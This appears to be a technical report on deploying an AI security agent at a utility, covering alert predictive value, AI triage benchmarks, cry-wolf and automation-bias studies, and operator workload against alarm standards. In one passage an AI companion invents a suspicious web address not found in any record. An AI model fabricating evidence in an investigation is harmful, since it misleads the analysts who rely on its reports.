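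In *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026), Amazon Web Services reports testing its own agent on 794 cases built from past incidents in cloud systems. The company says the agent recognised 97.1% of the real attacks and rejected 73.4% of the false alerts. The breakdown by type of attack implies a rejection rate nearer 69%, a discrepancy the paper doesn't explain. The company says experienced human analysts recognise 85% to 90% of real attacks and reject 70% to 80% of false alerts. It cites operational data for these figures but doesn't describe how the data were collected.

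A language model did less well in Canale's simulation, from late November. It removed 90% of the false positives it saw but also dismissed 31% to 44% of the attacks. Results improved when fixed rules sent the riskiest alerts straight to people and limited what the model could close. With Gemini 4 as the model, the complete system kept 61% of attacks, with 5.8 false positives a day. Gemini 4 dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to it, but it dismissed four in a further set of simulated networks.

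### What a second screening would do for the utility

The utility could put one of these systems between its agent and the operator. The table below applies the published error rates to the utility's 1.8 true and 200 false alerts a day. The last column multiplies the agent's 90% hit rate by the share of true alerts that remain after screening.

| Second screening | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Predictive value | Attacks that reach the operator |
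| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.8 | 200 | 0.9% | 90% |
| Amazon's agent (Begimher and colleagues) | 1.7 | 53 | 3% | 87% |
| Language model without fixed rules (Canale) | 1.0 to 1.2 | 20 | 5% to 6% | 50% to 62% |
| Simplest ALERT-BENCH method (Tsegai and colleagues) | 1.1 | 0.2 | 85% | 54% |
| AIDA (Tsegai and colleagues) | 1.7 | 2.3 | 43% | 87% |

The simplest ALERT-BENCH method has by far the best predictive value because, on the published scores, it wrongly escalated only one of 1,022 harmless alerts, but it also missed nearly half the attacks. A vendor could advertise an excellent predictive value for an agent that no utility should buy, so predictive value needs to be reported together with the share of attacks missed.

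AIDA's row again shows the effect of the base rate. On the benchmark, where 18% of the alerts it received concerned attacks, about 95% of the alerts it escalated were true. At the utility, only 0.9% of alerts concern attacks, so with the same error rates 43% of the escalated alerts would be true. A buyer should ask for hit and false-alarm rates and use the site's own base rate to calculate this share.

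All of these rows are probably too optimistic. They assume that the second system errs independently of the first, but both would read the same logs. The utility's 200 false alerts are also probably harder to recognise as harmless than those in ALERT-BENCH. One agent has already misjudged the utility's alerts, whereas ALERT-BENCH's harmless alerts included 433 ordinary, successful logins to a mail server.

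### When nobody knows the right answer

It is easier to check whether an alarm was right in a process plant than to check an AI agent's alert. A nuisance alarm usually reports a real measurement, whereas an agent's false alert is a mistaken inference, even if every fact in it may be correct. In one ALERT-BENCH case, AIDA's investigating model found seven successful logins to a mail account within three minutes and reported an attack with 95% confidence. The logins were real, but there were no failed attempts and none of the logins came from outside the network. The challenging model identified that a mail program reconnecting would produce the same pattern.

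Plant operators also discover what they missed sooner than a SOC does. If a tank's high-level alarm fails, the tank overflows and somebody sees the water. A SOC may never discover an intruder who copies a password and leaves. At the supercomputing centre, 4 of the 11 known attacks raised no relevant network alert, and the SOC learned of them from account owners or other sources. Even among the 227 known incidents, the reports gave a start time for only 54%, and neither count includes attacks that nobody discovered.

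This makes the hit rate the least reliable of the three numbers in the formula. Suppose the agent's alerts lead to 54 confirmed hostile sessions in a month, and other sources reveal 6 more. The hit rate appears to be 54 out of 60, or 90%. If another 20 went unnoticed, it was 54 out of 80, or 68%. Staged attacks help because the testers know which sessions are hostile, but they measure the hit rate only for methods the testers thought of. Canale's complete system caught 57% to 61% of attacks overall and 17% of types not used to tune it.

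Checking alerts by hand also introduces errors. When Begimher and colleagues had security engineers label their cases as real or false, the engineers agreed on 94.2%, even though the team had created the cases itself. At a low base rate, even a few errors can greatly distort the estimate. If reviewers at the utility wrongly called 1% of the 200 daily false alerts real, they would add 2 false alerts to the 1.8 genuine ones, and the measured predictive value would about double.

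Once the agent is running, the utility can find the predictive value without knowing the hit rate, by checking the alerts that arrive and counting how many were true. The formula is most useful beforehand, for comparing products or judging whether a trial is worthwhile. The utility should count each class of alert separately, since an agent might be right about half the controller changes it reports and hardly ever about unusual connections. Reviewers should record each alert as a successful attack, a failed attempt, a correct observation with a harmless cause, a mistaken inference or unresolved.

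When some alerts remain unresolved, the estimate can only be a range. If 100 checked alerts include 2 attacks, 74 that were not attacks and 24 that nobody could explain, the predictive value is between 2% and 26%. A small site may also wait months for its first confirmed attack. If none of its first 300 checked alerts is an attack, the usual statistical rule (three divided by the number checked) gives an upper limit of about 1% with 95% confidence, which is still consistent with the 0.9% in the example.

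## Predicting how operators respond to alerts that are often false

The utility's operator will receive about 200 alerts a day, of which about one in 112 is true. People who keep getting false alarms tend to answer later ones slowly or stop answering them, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Its strength depends mainly on the predictive value, whether the operator can check an alarm before acting, and how busy the operator is. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) provides the fullest laboratory evidence on all three and reviews the earlier research.

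### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

An operator can depend on an alarm system by acting when it signals, which is called compliance, and by staying passive when it is silent, which is called reliance. Meyer argued in 2004 that false alarms reduce compliance, while missed events reduce reliance. On this view, an operator who has stopped responding to a tank's high-level alarm after many false alarms may still take its silence to mean that the tank is fine.

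Predictive value is the property of alarms that an operator can learn from experience. The equivalent for silence is the negative predictive value, the share of silences during which nothing is wrong. The utility's agent leaves about 199,800 sessions a day unflagged, and on average 0.2 of them are hostile, so its silence is wrong about once in a million sessions. This error rate is low mostly because attacks are rare. Even an agent that never raised an alert would be wrong only once in 100,000 sessions. An operator will have good reason to trust the agent's silence about any one session, even though the agent misses one attack in ten.

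Researchers disagree about whether the two kinds of trust are separate. Manzey and colleagues cite several experiments in which false alarms also reduced reliance. They saw no obvious sign of this in their own experiments, but they had not designed those experiments to detect it. If false alerts do reduce reliance, the utility's operators would watch the plant more closely themselves, which would take time but might catch an attack the agent had missed.

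Earlier experiments also found that people respond less often and more slowly when more of the alarms are false. In 1995, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton tested alarms with predictive values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Most participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, a habit called probability matching. About 10% instead answered every alarm at 0.75 or none at 0.25. In the same year, Getty and colleagues found that participants mostly answered quickly when the predictive value was 0.39 or higher, and clearly slowed down at 0.25.

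Matching works badly, though it may feel like a reasonable compromise. An operator who answers a quarter of the alarms without being able to tell which are real will miss about three-quarters of the real events.

### Four experiments on false alarms and cross-checks

Manzey and colleagues put 256 students in a simulated chemical plant control room. About six containers of product passed an inspection point each minute. An alarm system showed a red light if it classified the product as faulty and a green light if not, and the participant had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass. Meanwhile, the participant did mental arithmetic to order chemicals.

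The alarm system always caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers varied only the share of containers that were faulty, from 5% to 81%, which raised the predictive value (the share of alarms that were correct) from 0.1 to 0.9. Each participant worked at one of five levels of predictive value. They practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after each wrong decision, and the researchers then told them exactly how often the lights were right. A correct decision earned two points, a wrong one lost two, and the points affected their pay.

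| Experiment | Participants | Time to check an alarm | Other work | Ignored over 90% of alarms at a predictive value of 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 56 | No check possible | Ordering chemicals | 7 of 12 |
| 2 | 80 | About 8 seconds | Ordering chemicals | 0 of 16 |
| 3 | 60 | About 14 seconds | Ordering chemicals | At most 1 of 12 |
| 4 | 60 | About 8 seconds | Ordering chemicals and changing coolant | 3 of 12 |

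When participants could not check alarms, 16 of the 21 at the two highest predictive values answered at least 90% of them. Of the 35 at predictive values of 0.5 or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 answered some, and three answered nearly all. The average response rate at 0.1 was about 16%, which resembles probability matching but hides how differently individuals behaved. Even those who answered only some alarms usually answered more than matching would predict, such as 66% at a predictive value of 0.5.

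In the second experiment, participants could open a menu, select a container and view an image that always showed its true condition. They couldn't order chemicals while checking. The researchers expected checking to peak at 0.5, where an alarm is hardest to judge, and expected people at 0.1 to ignore alarms as before. Instead, checking was the most common response at every level up to 0.7. Nobody ignored more than 90% of alarms, even at 0.1, where nine checks in ten found nothing wrong.

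Participants did best with the least trustworthy alarms. They made the right decision on 98% of alarms at a predictive value of 0.1, but on only 82% at 0.7, where they more often acted without checking. Checking took time, and at predictive values of 0.5 or less, participants placed about 19% fewer chemical orders than people in the first experiment.

Adding another task affected responses much more than making each check nearly twice as long, which had little effect. In the fourth experiment, participants also had to change coolant by opening and closing valves in the right order, and the group at 0.1 went back to ignoring most of its alarms. Checking was still the most common response at 0.3, but at 0.7 most participants now acted on the alarm directly.

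An earlier review by Bliss is consistent with this. In his own studies, 0% to 12% of participants answered all or none of the alarms when they could check them, compared with up to 52% when they could not. For the utility, the results suggest that an easy cross-check helps a lot, but that other work can cancel the benefit. The slowest check tested took 14 seconds, while looking up a maintenance booking and reading a separate gauge could take minutes, so the results don't show that slow checks are harmless.

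The experiments differ from a control room in other ways. The participants were students, each block of 100 containers lasted about 13 minutes, and responding took a couple of clicks. The penalty for a missed fault was no larger than for a false alarm. Manzey and colleagues suspect that this encouraged people to ignore alarms, so an operator who fears flooding a street might check more often.

The experiments differ most from the utility's situation in predictive value. The lowest value tested was 10%, about eleven times the utility's 0.9%. At 10%, a participant saw about 42 alarms per 100 containers, roughly four of them true, so checking turned up a true alarm every few minutes. The utility's operator could check 100 alerts and have a 41% chance of finding nothing real. The checking habit may well fade under those conditions, but these experiments didn't test them.

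### How ignoring alarms can be correct and unsafe

The students who ignored nearly every alarm were not necessarily careless. If *p* is the predictive value and the person cannot check the alarms, acting on every alarm is right with probability *p*, and ignoring every alarm is right with probability 1 − *p*. Matching, or acting on a share *p* of alarms, is right with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², because the person acts on a share *p* of the true alarms and ignores a share 1 − *p* of the false ones. When *p* is below one half, ignoring every alarm is therefore right more often than either alternative.

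| Predictive value | Act on all | Match the share of true alarms | Ignore all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9% (the utility) | 0.9% correct | 98.2% correct | 99.1% correct |
| 30% | 30% correct | 58% correct | 70% correct |
| 50% | 50% correct | 50% correct | 50% correct |
| 70% | 70% correct | 58% correct | 30% correct |

When fewer than 50% of alerts are true, an operator handles the highest proportion correctly by ignoring them all. At the utility, an operator who never opened an alert would be right 99.1% of the time but would miss every attack the agent had found. A manager who judged operators by this proportion would be rewarding them for ignoring alerts.

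The score is misleading because it counts both kinds of mistake equally. At the utility, acting on an alert without checking it makes sense only if a missed attack costs more than 111 times as much as an unnecessary response. Checking first is easier to justify. If a check takes five minutes and always gives the right answer, the operator spends about 560 minutes on checks for each attack found, because only one alert in 112 is true. Checking is therefore worthwhile if a missed attack would cost the utility more than about nine hours of an operator's work. An overflow in the major-harm category would easily cost that much. This assumes that the operator has five minutes for every alert.

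Manzey and colleagues recommend binding orders to respond to every alarm when missing a real problem would have serious consequences and nobody can check whether an alarm is true. Airline pilots work under such a rule when their collision-avoidance system sounds. At the utility, a rule like this would cause about 200 needless interventions a day, some of them on working pumps. A binding rule could still help, but it should require the operator to check each alert before intervening.

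### Air traffic controllers as contrary evidence

The best field evidence against a general cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic control, where software warns controllers that two aircraft may come too close. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) analysed radar data around 495 of these alerts, of which 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they were leaving true ones unanswered or responding to them later. Often they had changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared. The conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), also found that centres with more false alerts did not have more cases of aircraft actually coming too close.

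Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had found the opposite in a laboratory study, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*. Student pilots monitored a traffic warning while doing a tracking task similar to flying. As the warnings became more prone to false alerts, the students complied with them less and did better on the tracking task.

The simplest explanation for the difference is that controllers watch the aircraft on radar all day, so they already have the information to cross-check every alert. More than half of the alerts in the controller study were also true, and Getty's participants still answered quickly at that level. I therefore read the controller study as support for cross-checks rather than as proof that false alerts do no harm.

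The utility's operator has a similar live view of the plant, with tank levels and pump speeds on the screen, but no comparable view of network sessions. When a conflict was hard to visualise, the controllers depended more on the system to warn them but complied less with its alerts. That may be closer to the position of a plant operator reading about a suspicious login.

An unanswered alert is also hard to interpret. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, a study of US facilities, found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, many of which were very brief. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts at en-route centres were nuisances, along with 91% of low-altitude warnings. But they based the estimate partly on whether and when controllers responded. If a missing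 response counts as evidence that an alert was a nuisance, the figure can't show whether controllers were right not to respond.

Predictive values as low as the utility's occur in real use. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) covers 315 conflict alerts from a West African air traffic control system over 11 months. Experts classified 313 as false, a predictive value of 0.6%. Two true alerts are too few to estimate how often controllers would act on one.

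### How security staff judge doubtful alerts

Security experiments are fewer, and they don't show a simple cry-wolf effect either. *Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020) describes a test in which 51 people each judged 50 "impossible travel" alerts, which flag logins to one account from two distant cities too close together in time for the user to have travelled between them. Half of the alerts were false for 25 participants, and 86% were false for the other 26. Everyone had a written playbook with typical travel times and common harmless explanations, such as a phone that connects through its home country while its owner is abroad.

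On average, participants judged 75% of alerts correctly in the first group and 76% in the second. Dismissing every alert would have scored 86% in the second group. Participants in that group scored lower because they kept taking alerts seriously. They made about 12 mistakes each, and only seven alerts were true, so they must have escalated at least five harmless ones. But they had no time limit and no other work, and Manzey's students also kept checking under those conditions.

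In *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (2019), Roden, Layman and colleagues suggest that analysts grow comfortable with high false-alarm rates because false alerts teach them what normal activity looks like. They base this partly on Roden's own experience as an analyst. The explanation is plausible, but analysts who were starting to dismiss alerts out of habit might also say they felt comfortable.

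In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave twelve analysts at a European SOC 30 minutes to judge six real alerts from their own network, using their normal tools but no AI. The analysts decided whether each alert was true and wrote down why. They got 60 of the 72 judgements right (83%), but correctly explained only 22 of those 60.

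In one case, a firewall rule for software developers had triggered alerts about ordinary work. Eleven analysts correctly called it a false alarm, but only one could explain why. Some participants confirmed that they had relied on what felt normal. This intuition is useful when most alerts are harmless, but it may fail on an attack that resembles routine work. Three of the 12 dismissed a real alert about a machine trying to contact an attacker's server. One participant, who finished in 18 minutes, explained that it was "OK" because the system had prevented the action.

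Many analysts complained of missing information, but nearly everything they wanted was in the logs or the company's equipment list. The three who did best compared several log fields with that list. Operators who have to find a cross-check elsewhere in the system may therefore behave differently from Manzey and colleagues' participants, who had a button for it on the main screen. The utility should put the relevant gauge reading next to the alert, and it shouldn't treat a correct verdict as proof that the operator checked anything.

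### Over-trust in an agent's "safe" verdicts

A tank alarm is either on or off, but a defence agent can also investigate an event and report that it is harmless. People seem to treat that report much as the students Manzey studied treated a green light.

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, measured this with 167 professional security analysts. Bono works at Microsoft, which makes the agent. Each analyst sorted 25 emails that employees had reported as possible phishing. A control group of 52 worked without AI. Another 56 saw the agent's verdict and could open a short explanation of it. The researchers told this group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

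The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so the researchers planted some. For each one, they changed the agent's verdict on a malicious email to "not malicious" and attached the explanation for a similar harmless email. A fake Microsoft 365 message, for example, came with the explanation for a genuine one. They made sure that nothing in the explanation obviously contradicted the email.

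| Email and agent's verdict | Analysts' mistake | With the agent | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious, wrongly labelled "not malicious" | Missed the attack | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, wrongly labelled "malicious" | Called it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correctly labelled "not malicious" | Called it malicious | 14% | 35% |

Analysts who saw a false "not malicious" verdict missed the attack 2.7 times as often as those working alone. A false "malicious" verdict made a difference of only six percentage points, which could be due to chance. Bono concludes that analysts did not automatically accept "malicious" verdicts. They agreed more readily with "not malicious" verdicts, which helped when the agent was right and hurt when it was wrong.

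The verdict may not account for the whole difference. The agent also sorted the queue, so each mislabelled attack came after the emails marked malicious and among 19 harmless ones, whereas the control group saw its emails in random order. Bono had a third group with the sorted queue but no verdicts. That group could separate the two effects, but Bono reports these error rates only for the other groups. Pay also depended on speed. The finding is still strong enough to use in planning, and because the researchers planted the mistakes, it reflects the analysts' behaviour more than one 2025 product.

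It also agrees with the laboratory results on silence. When 98% of green lights were correct, Manzey's participants checked almost none of them. When 93% were correct, participants checked about 40% of them if they had one other task and about 9% if they had two. Bono's 95% falls between those levels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the wider tendency, automation bias, as relying too heavily on automated output while discounting contradictory information. According to the report, the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result.

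*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a trial in a working SOC where analysts were sceptical of some verdicts drafted by an AI companion. The analyst and the companion disagreed outright on seven tickets, and each time the companion had drafted "malicious" and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. In some of these cases, the analysts had noticed that the system had already blocked the traffic. The companion may never have called a real attack benign, or it may have done so without anyone noticing. Counting how often staff overrule an agent can't distinguish between these possibilities.

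### Whether the agent's own explanation is a cross-check

A cross-check compares an alert with independent information. An operator who carefully reads the agent's written reasoning usually learns only why the agent raised the alert, but may feel that they have checked it.

A check is useful to the extent that its result differs between true and false alerts. If the agent writes equally convincing explanations for both, an alert still has a 0.9% chance of being true after the operator reads its explanation. The operator could instead compare each alert with a source the agent has not used, such as the contractor's own work diary. If the diary accounts for 95% of the false alerts and none of the true ones, 10 false alerts a day remain unexplained, along with the 1.8 true ones, so an unexplained alert has a 15% chance of being true. A second independent source of the same quality would leave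 one false alert every two days and raise that chance to 78%.

These percentages are invented, but they show why repeating the agent's search helps so little. The agent has already looked for a maintenance booking, and its false alerts are the cases where it didn't find one. An operator who checks the same booking system will usually not find one either. The operator might discover that the agent misread or invented a record, which is useful, but would learn nothing new about whether the contractor was there.

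Agents do invent records. In one ticket in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, the companion named a web address as suspicious that fitted the pattern in the alert but appeared neither there nor in any search result. On another ticket, the alert linked to a page about a known password-stealing program as background documentation, and the paper attributes the companion's wrong verdict to confusion about the ticket. An operator could catch either mistake by opening the underlying record, but probably not by reading only the summary, because an invented address can look as plausible as a real one.

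Asking a second agent is better than rereading the first one's explanation, but the two may share the same weaknesses. Tsegai and colleagues tested five common methods on the same model, and all five missed the same 26 of 225 attack alerts. Given each method's miss rate, independent errors would have produced between 4 and 22 shared misses. Their AIDA system caught 23 of the 26, partly because it searched differently. Only ten of its attack investigations ran into an empty search result, compared with between 97 and 208 for the other methods. They also report 31 cases in which AIDA correctly reversed its investigating model's decision to escalate a harmless alert. A second agent can therefore catch bad reasoning about the records, but if an intruder has altered the records, both agents will be reasoning from the same false evidence.

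An explanation is still useful if it directs the operator to a real check. For example, "Controller 4 received a new program at 02:14; compare tank level with the mechanical gauge" gives the operator a check that could prove the agent wrong. However, a normal reading wouldn't rule out an intruder who has changed the program but not yet used it. Manzey's participants had a check that was always right, and the researchers acknowledge that it is still unclear how good a check has to be for people to keep using it.

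A persuasive explanation could even make matters worse if operators feel that reading it is a form of checking and so don't check the gauge. Bono's trial is consistent with this but can't confirm it, because the analysts saw the verdict and the explanation together.

### What to expect from the utility's operators

The table below gives predictions for the utility. The rows for 30% and above follow the experiments fairly closely, while the 1% row extrapolates from results at 10%.

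| Predictive value | No independent check | Easy check, moderate workload | Easy check, heavy workload |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 1% | Most operators ignore nearly all alerts | Operators check at first, then probably less and less | Operators ignore most alerts |
| 30% to 50% | Some ignore nearly all, others act on a share | Operators check most alerts | Checking is still the commonest response |
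| 70% | Operators act on nearly all alerts | Operators check most alerts but act on more of them directly | Operators act on most alerts without checking |
| 90% | Operators act on nearly all alerts | Operators act on most alerts without checking | Operators act on most alerts without checking |

Only 0.9% of the alerts are currently real, so the utility should expect them to lose their effect on operators, however serious each one sounds. Training operators to take alerts seriously is unlikely to be enough by itself, since ignoring them will seem right more than 99% of the time. An independent gauge beside each alert would help, but only if operators have time to look at it.

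If the utility added a screening system such as AIDA, the predictive value might reach about 43%. Operators would then be likely to respond inconsistently. Without a way to check alerts, one operator might act on most of them and another might ignore them, so the response to an attack would depend on who was on shift. The utility should look at each operator's responses separately, because an average response rate would hide these differences, as it did in Manzey's first experiment. With a good way to check alerts and a manageable workload, a predictive value in this middle range could work well.

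Above a predictive value of about 70%, over-trust becomes the larger concern. At a predictive value of 10%, the utility's operator would get 18 alerts a day and, at the error rates in Manzey's second experiment, misjudge 2% of them, or about one every three days. At 70%, the operator would get 2.6 alerts a day but misjudge 18%, or about one every two days. The comparison is rough because the experiment raised the predictive value by making faults more common, not by improving the alarm system. It still suggests that a much better agent might not lead to fewer wrong decisions unless operators keep checking.

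Operators also cannot learn anything about missed attacks from a high predictive value. With the simplest ALERT-BENCH method, for example, most alerts would be real, but nearly half the attacks would produce no alert. The operator would have good reason to trust the alerts, and would probably also trust that no alert means no attack. Operators would not discover this mistake in their daily work unless somebody found the missed attacks by other means.

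## Working out how many alerts one operator can handle

Even an easy check takes time, and many of Manzey's students stopped checking the least reliable alarms once they had enough other work. The utility must therefore work out how many alerts its operator can handle in a shift. Process plants use a limit on alarms per ten minutes. The agent's 202 alerts a day fall within that limit, but investigating them could take more than 24 hours of work.

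### The limits for steady running

EEMUA 191 and ISA-18.2 both give limits on the average number of new alarms one operator receives while the plant is running normally. Separate limits apply to the floods of alarms that follow a breakdown.

| Average rate per operator | EEMUA 191 | ISA-18.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in ten minutes | Very likely to be acceptable | Very likely to be acceptable |
| 2 in ten minutes | Manageable | Maximum manageable |
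| 5 in ten minutes | Likely to be over-demanding | Over the maximum |
| More than 10 in ten minutes | Very likely to be unacceptable | Over the maximum |

The EEMUA column follows Hurst's *Alarms should not undermine safety and productivity* (2007). The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Principles for alarm system design* (2001) has the same bands for offshore platforms. Siemens lists the ISA figures and notes that they apply to at least 30 days of data. Engineers often quote the ISA figures as daily totals, which are about 150 and 300 alarms in Hollifield's *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates*.

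These numbers come mostly from judgement. David Strobhar, a human-factors engineer who works with refineries, said in Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* (2010) that EEMUA's limits were generally consensus estimates and that ISA had essentially reused them. VanCamp, a voting member of the ISA committee, writes in *Alarm Management By the Numbers* that the published targets come largely from the practical experience of the companies on the committees, and calls for more research to validate them.

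One reason for the limit of one alarm in ten minutes is that the IChemE Safety Centre expects an operator to take about ten minutes, on average, to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the reading recover. If the alarm is for a tank that is 90% full, the operator would spend much of that time waiting for the level to fall and could do other work meanwhile. The higher limit of two alarms in ten minutes only makes sense if operators can overlap their work in this way, because two alarms that each needed ten minutes of undivided attention would take 20 minutes.

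Some alarms need much more attention than others. Hollifield compares an alarm for a stopped pump with one for a high level in a tank that has three inlets and three outlets. The operator responds to the first by restarting the pump or switching to the spare, but any combination of the six flows might have caused the second. An operator could therefore handle several stopped pumps in ten minutes, but perhaps only a few of the tank alarms in an hour. Hollifield concludes that the acceptable alarm rate over a short period depends on the alarms themselves.

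### What plants achieve

*Alarming performance* (Bransby and Jenkinson, 1998) reports a survey of chemical and power plants for HSE. According to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, the rate in the HSE study was five alarms in ten minutes, which EEMUA would rate as likely to be over-demanding.

A later industry study found lower alarm rates. Some experienced engineers had called EEMUA's targets unrealistic, so the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, an industry research group, collected 90 months of data from 37 consoles at its members' sites. One operator normally ran each console. According to Chemical Processing, the mean was 2.3 alarms in ten minutes and the median was 1.77, so a typical console was within the maximum of two, and some busy ones pulled the mean above it. Hewitt and Andow (2009) concluded in *Improved Process Performance Using "Best Practices"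 in Alarm Management* that sites can reach EEMUA's two best bands and stay there. Member companies had probably put more effort into managing their alarms than most, so the average plant may do worse.

The 37-console study shows that plants can meet the limit. To show that the limit is set at the right level, it would also need evidence that operators make more mistakes above it. Alarm counts can also overstate operators' workload. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, by Stanton, Harrison and colleagues, cites a 1983 study of a fertiliser plant by Kragt and Bonten, in which only 7% of alarms led the operator to act.

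### Experiments with students and professional operators

The Center for Operator Performance, Strobhar's consortium of operating companies and equipment vendors, paid Louisiana State University to test the limits. In the first experiment, more than 30 students ran a simulated pipeline and received 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 alarms in ten minutes. The researchers measured how quickly the students acknowledged each alarm and started correcting the fault, and whether they responded correctly.

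Response times were about the same at every rate from 1 to 10, but significantly longer at 20. At 20, students also performed about 40% better when the screen grouped alarms by priority than when it listed them in order of arrival. Harvey, Uhack and Bégat (2015), in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room operators*, report the same pattern and recommend a maximum of one alarm a minute, five times ISA's maximum.

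The first experiment was limited because it tested students rather than operators, and for only ten minutes. The second, described in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (2011), used 25 pipeline and refinery operators. Each ran six one-hour scenarios, at rates of 15, 20, 25 or 30 alarms per ten minutes. Unlike the first, this experiment used the recommended mix of priorities, in which most alarms are low priority.

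The professionals took an average of 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 seconds at the highest. A queue began to form at 30 alarms in ten minutes. The arithmetic agrees:

| Alarms in ten minutes | Seconds per alarm | Work in each 600 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 19 | 285 seconds |
| 30 | 26 | 780 seconds |

At 26 seconds each, an operator can finish about 23 of the 30 alarms in ten minutes, which leaves seven waiting. If operators had still needed only 19 seconds per alarm, all 30 would have taken 570 seconds and they would just have kept up. Chemical Processing attributes the queue to the extra time operators spent assessing new alarms. The calculation is rough because it treats the whole 26 seconds as work and assumes that operators handled one alarm at a time.

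As alarms became more frequent, the operators kept their response times for high-priority and medium-priority alarms about the same by spending less time on low-priority ones. Professionals and students performed about equally at 10 alarms in ten minutes, but at 20 the professionals were about twice as fast.

The results may exaggerate how strict the standard limits are, though Chemical Processing does call those limits conservative. The simulated alarms took less than half a minute each, whereas the IChemE Safety Centre allows ten minutes for a real one. The experiment also measured the most alarms operators could handle with no other work. Strobhar and Harvey warn in the Chemical Processing article that alarm rates have limited meaning unless the target also specifies how much other work the operator has.

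### Whether the rate or the share of useful signals matters more

Removing useless alarms reduces the number that arrive and raises the share that matter. Stanton and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these two effects.

Forty-five people watched a scrolling list of messages taken from a real power plant, such as "TURBINE CONTROL OIL PS FAULTY". For each message, they clicked one of four buttons if it matched a target alarm, or a fifth button if it didn't. In spare moments, they judged whether pairs of rotated shapes were the same, as a stand-in for an operator's other monitoring. Messages arrived every 1, 4 or 8 seconds, and 2%, 6% or 10% of them were targets. Five people worked under each of the nine combinations.

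People detected targets less well when messages arrived every second than when they arrived every 4 or 8 seconds. Detection did not differ significantly between the two slower rates. The share of targets made no significant difference at any speed. Performance on the shapes did not change either.

The experiment had only five people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of the share of targets. Even the effect of arrival rate only just reached statistical significance. The participants weren't control-room staff, and the slowest rate was 75 messages in ten minutes, far above any rate the utility expects.

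The task also leaves out the utility's main difficulty, which is that a false alert about a pump controller can look exactly like a true one. Participants could recognise targets by reading them. The result therefore doesn't contradict the cry-wolf effect, but it does suggest that people can sort through many irrelevant messages, given a few seconds for each, when the text shows which ones are relevant. Stanton and colleagues also cite a more realistic simulation by Hollywell and Marshall, who considered 15 messages a minute (150 in ten minutes, or one every four seconds) comfortable for control-room operators with no other tasks.

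### From a count to hours of work

These capacities vary because the tasks take different amounts of time. Hollywell and Marshall's operators took four seconds to read each message. The Louisiana State University operators took about 20 to 25 seconds to correct each simulated fault. An operator who investigates a possible intrusion has to read the alert, compare a gauge reading, look up the maintenance work and perhaps phone a contractor.

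At the utility, 202 alerts a day average 1.4 every ten minutes. This is above the level that both documents call very likely to be acceptable, but within the maximum of two. A manager relying only on the alarm standard could reasonably approve this load. But the limit covers every alert and alarm on the console. If the operator already receives 100 process alarms a day, the total of 302 averages 2.1 every ten minutes, slightly over the maximum.

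The workload calculation gives a very different answer:

hours of work a day = alerts a day × average minutes per alert / 60

If each investigation takes ten minutes, 202 alerts need 33.6 hours of work a day. One operator on duty around the clock provides 24 hours, so the utility would need two people on duty at all times just to investigate the agent's alerts. Together they would find 1.8 attacks a day.

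The ten-minute figure is an assumption, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. As a rough comparison, Moosmann and colleagues allowed analysts an average of five minutes per alert in their test. At that speed, the utility's alerts would take 16.8 hours a day, or 70% of an operator's time. But the researchers set that limit, and most of the analysts' verdicts came without a correct explanation, so a proper investigation may well take longer.

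The utility should run a trial to measure the mean time from when an operator opens an alert to when they record a verdict. It should use the mean rather than the median because the mean determines the total work. If nine alerts take four minutes each and the tenth takes 64, the median is four minutes but the mean is ten. The trial should take place when operators have time to investigate properly. Overloaded operators rush, as the professionals did with low-priority alarms, and their shorter times would make an impossible workload look manageable.

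The utility also needs to know how much time the operator can spare. VanCamp recommends surveying operators and studying the site's own disturbances before setting targets. Suppose this shows that the operator can spend 15 minutes of every hour on the agent's alerts, or six hours a day. That is enough for 36 alerts a day at ten minutes each, or 72 at five. Thirty-six alerts a day is one every 40 minutes, a quarter of the rate listed in the standards as very likely to be acceptable.

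The next table applies the calculation to three of the screening systems already compared, using the same published error rates.

| Second screening | Alerts a day | Alerts in ten minutes | Work at 5 minutes each | Work at 10 minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 202 | 1.4 | 16.8 hours | 33.6 hours |
| Amazon's agent | 55 | 0.4 | 4.6 hours | 9.1 hours |
| Language model without fixed rules | 21 | 0.15 | 1.8 hours | 3.5 hours |
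| AIDA | 4 | 0.03 | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |

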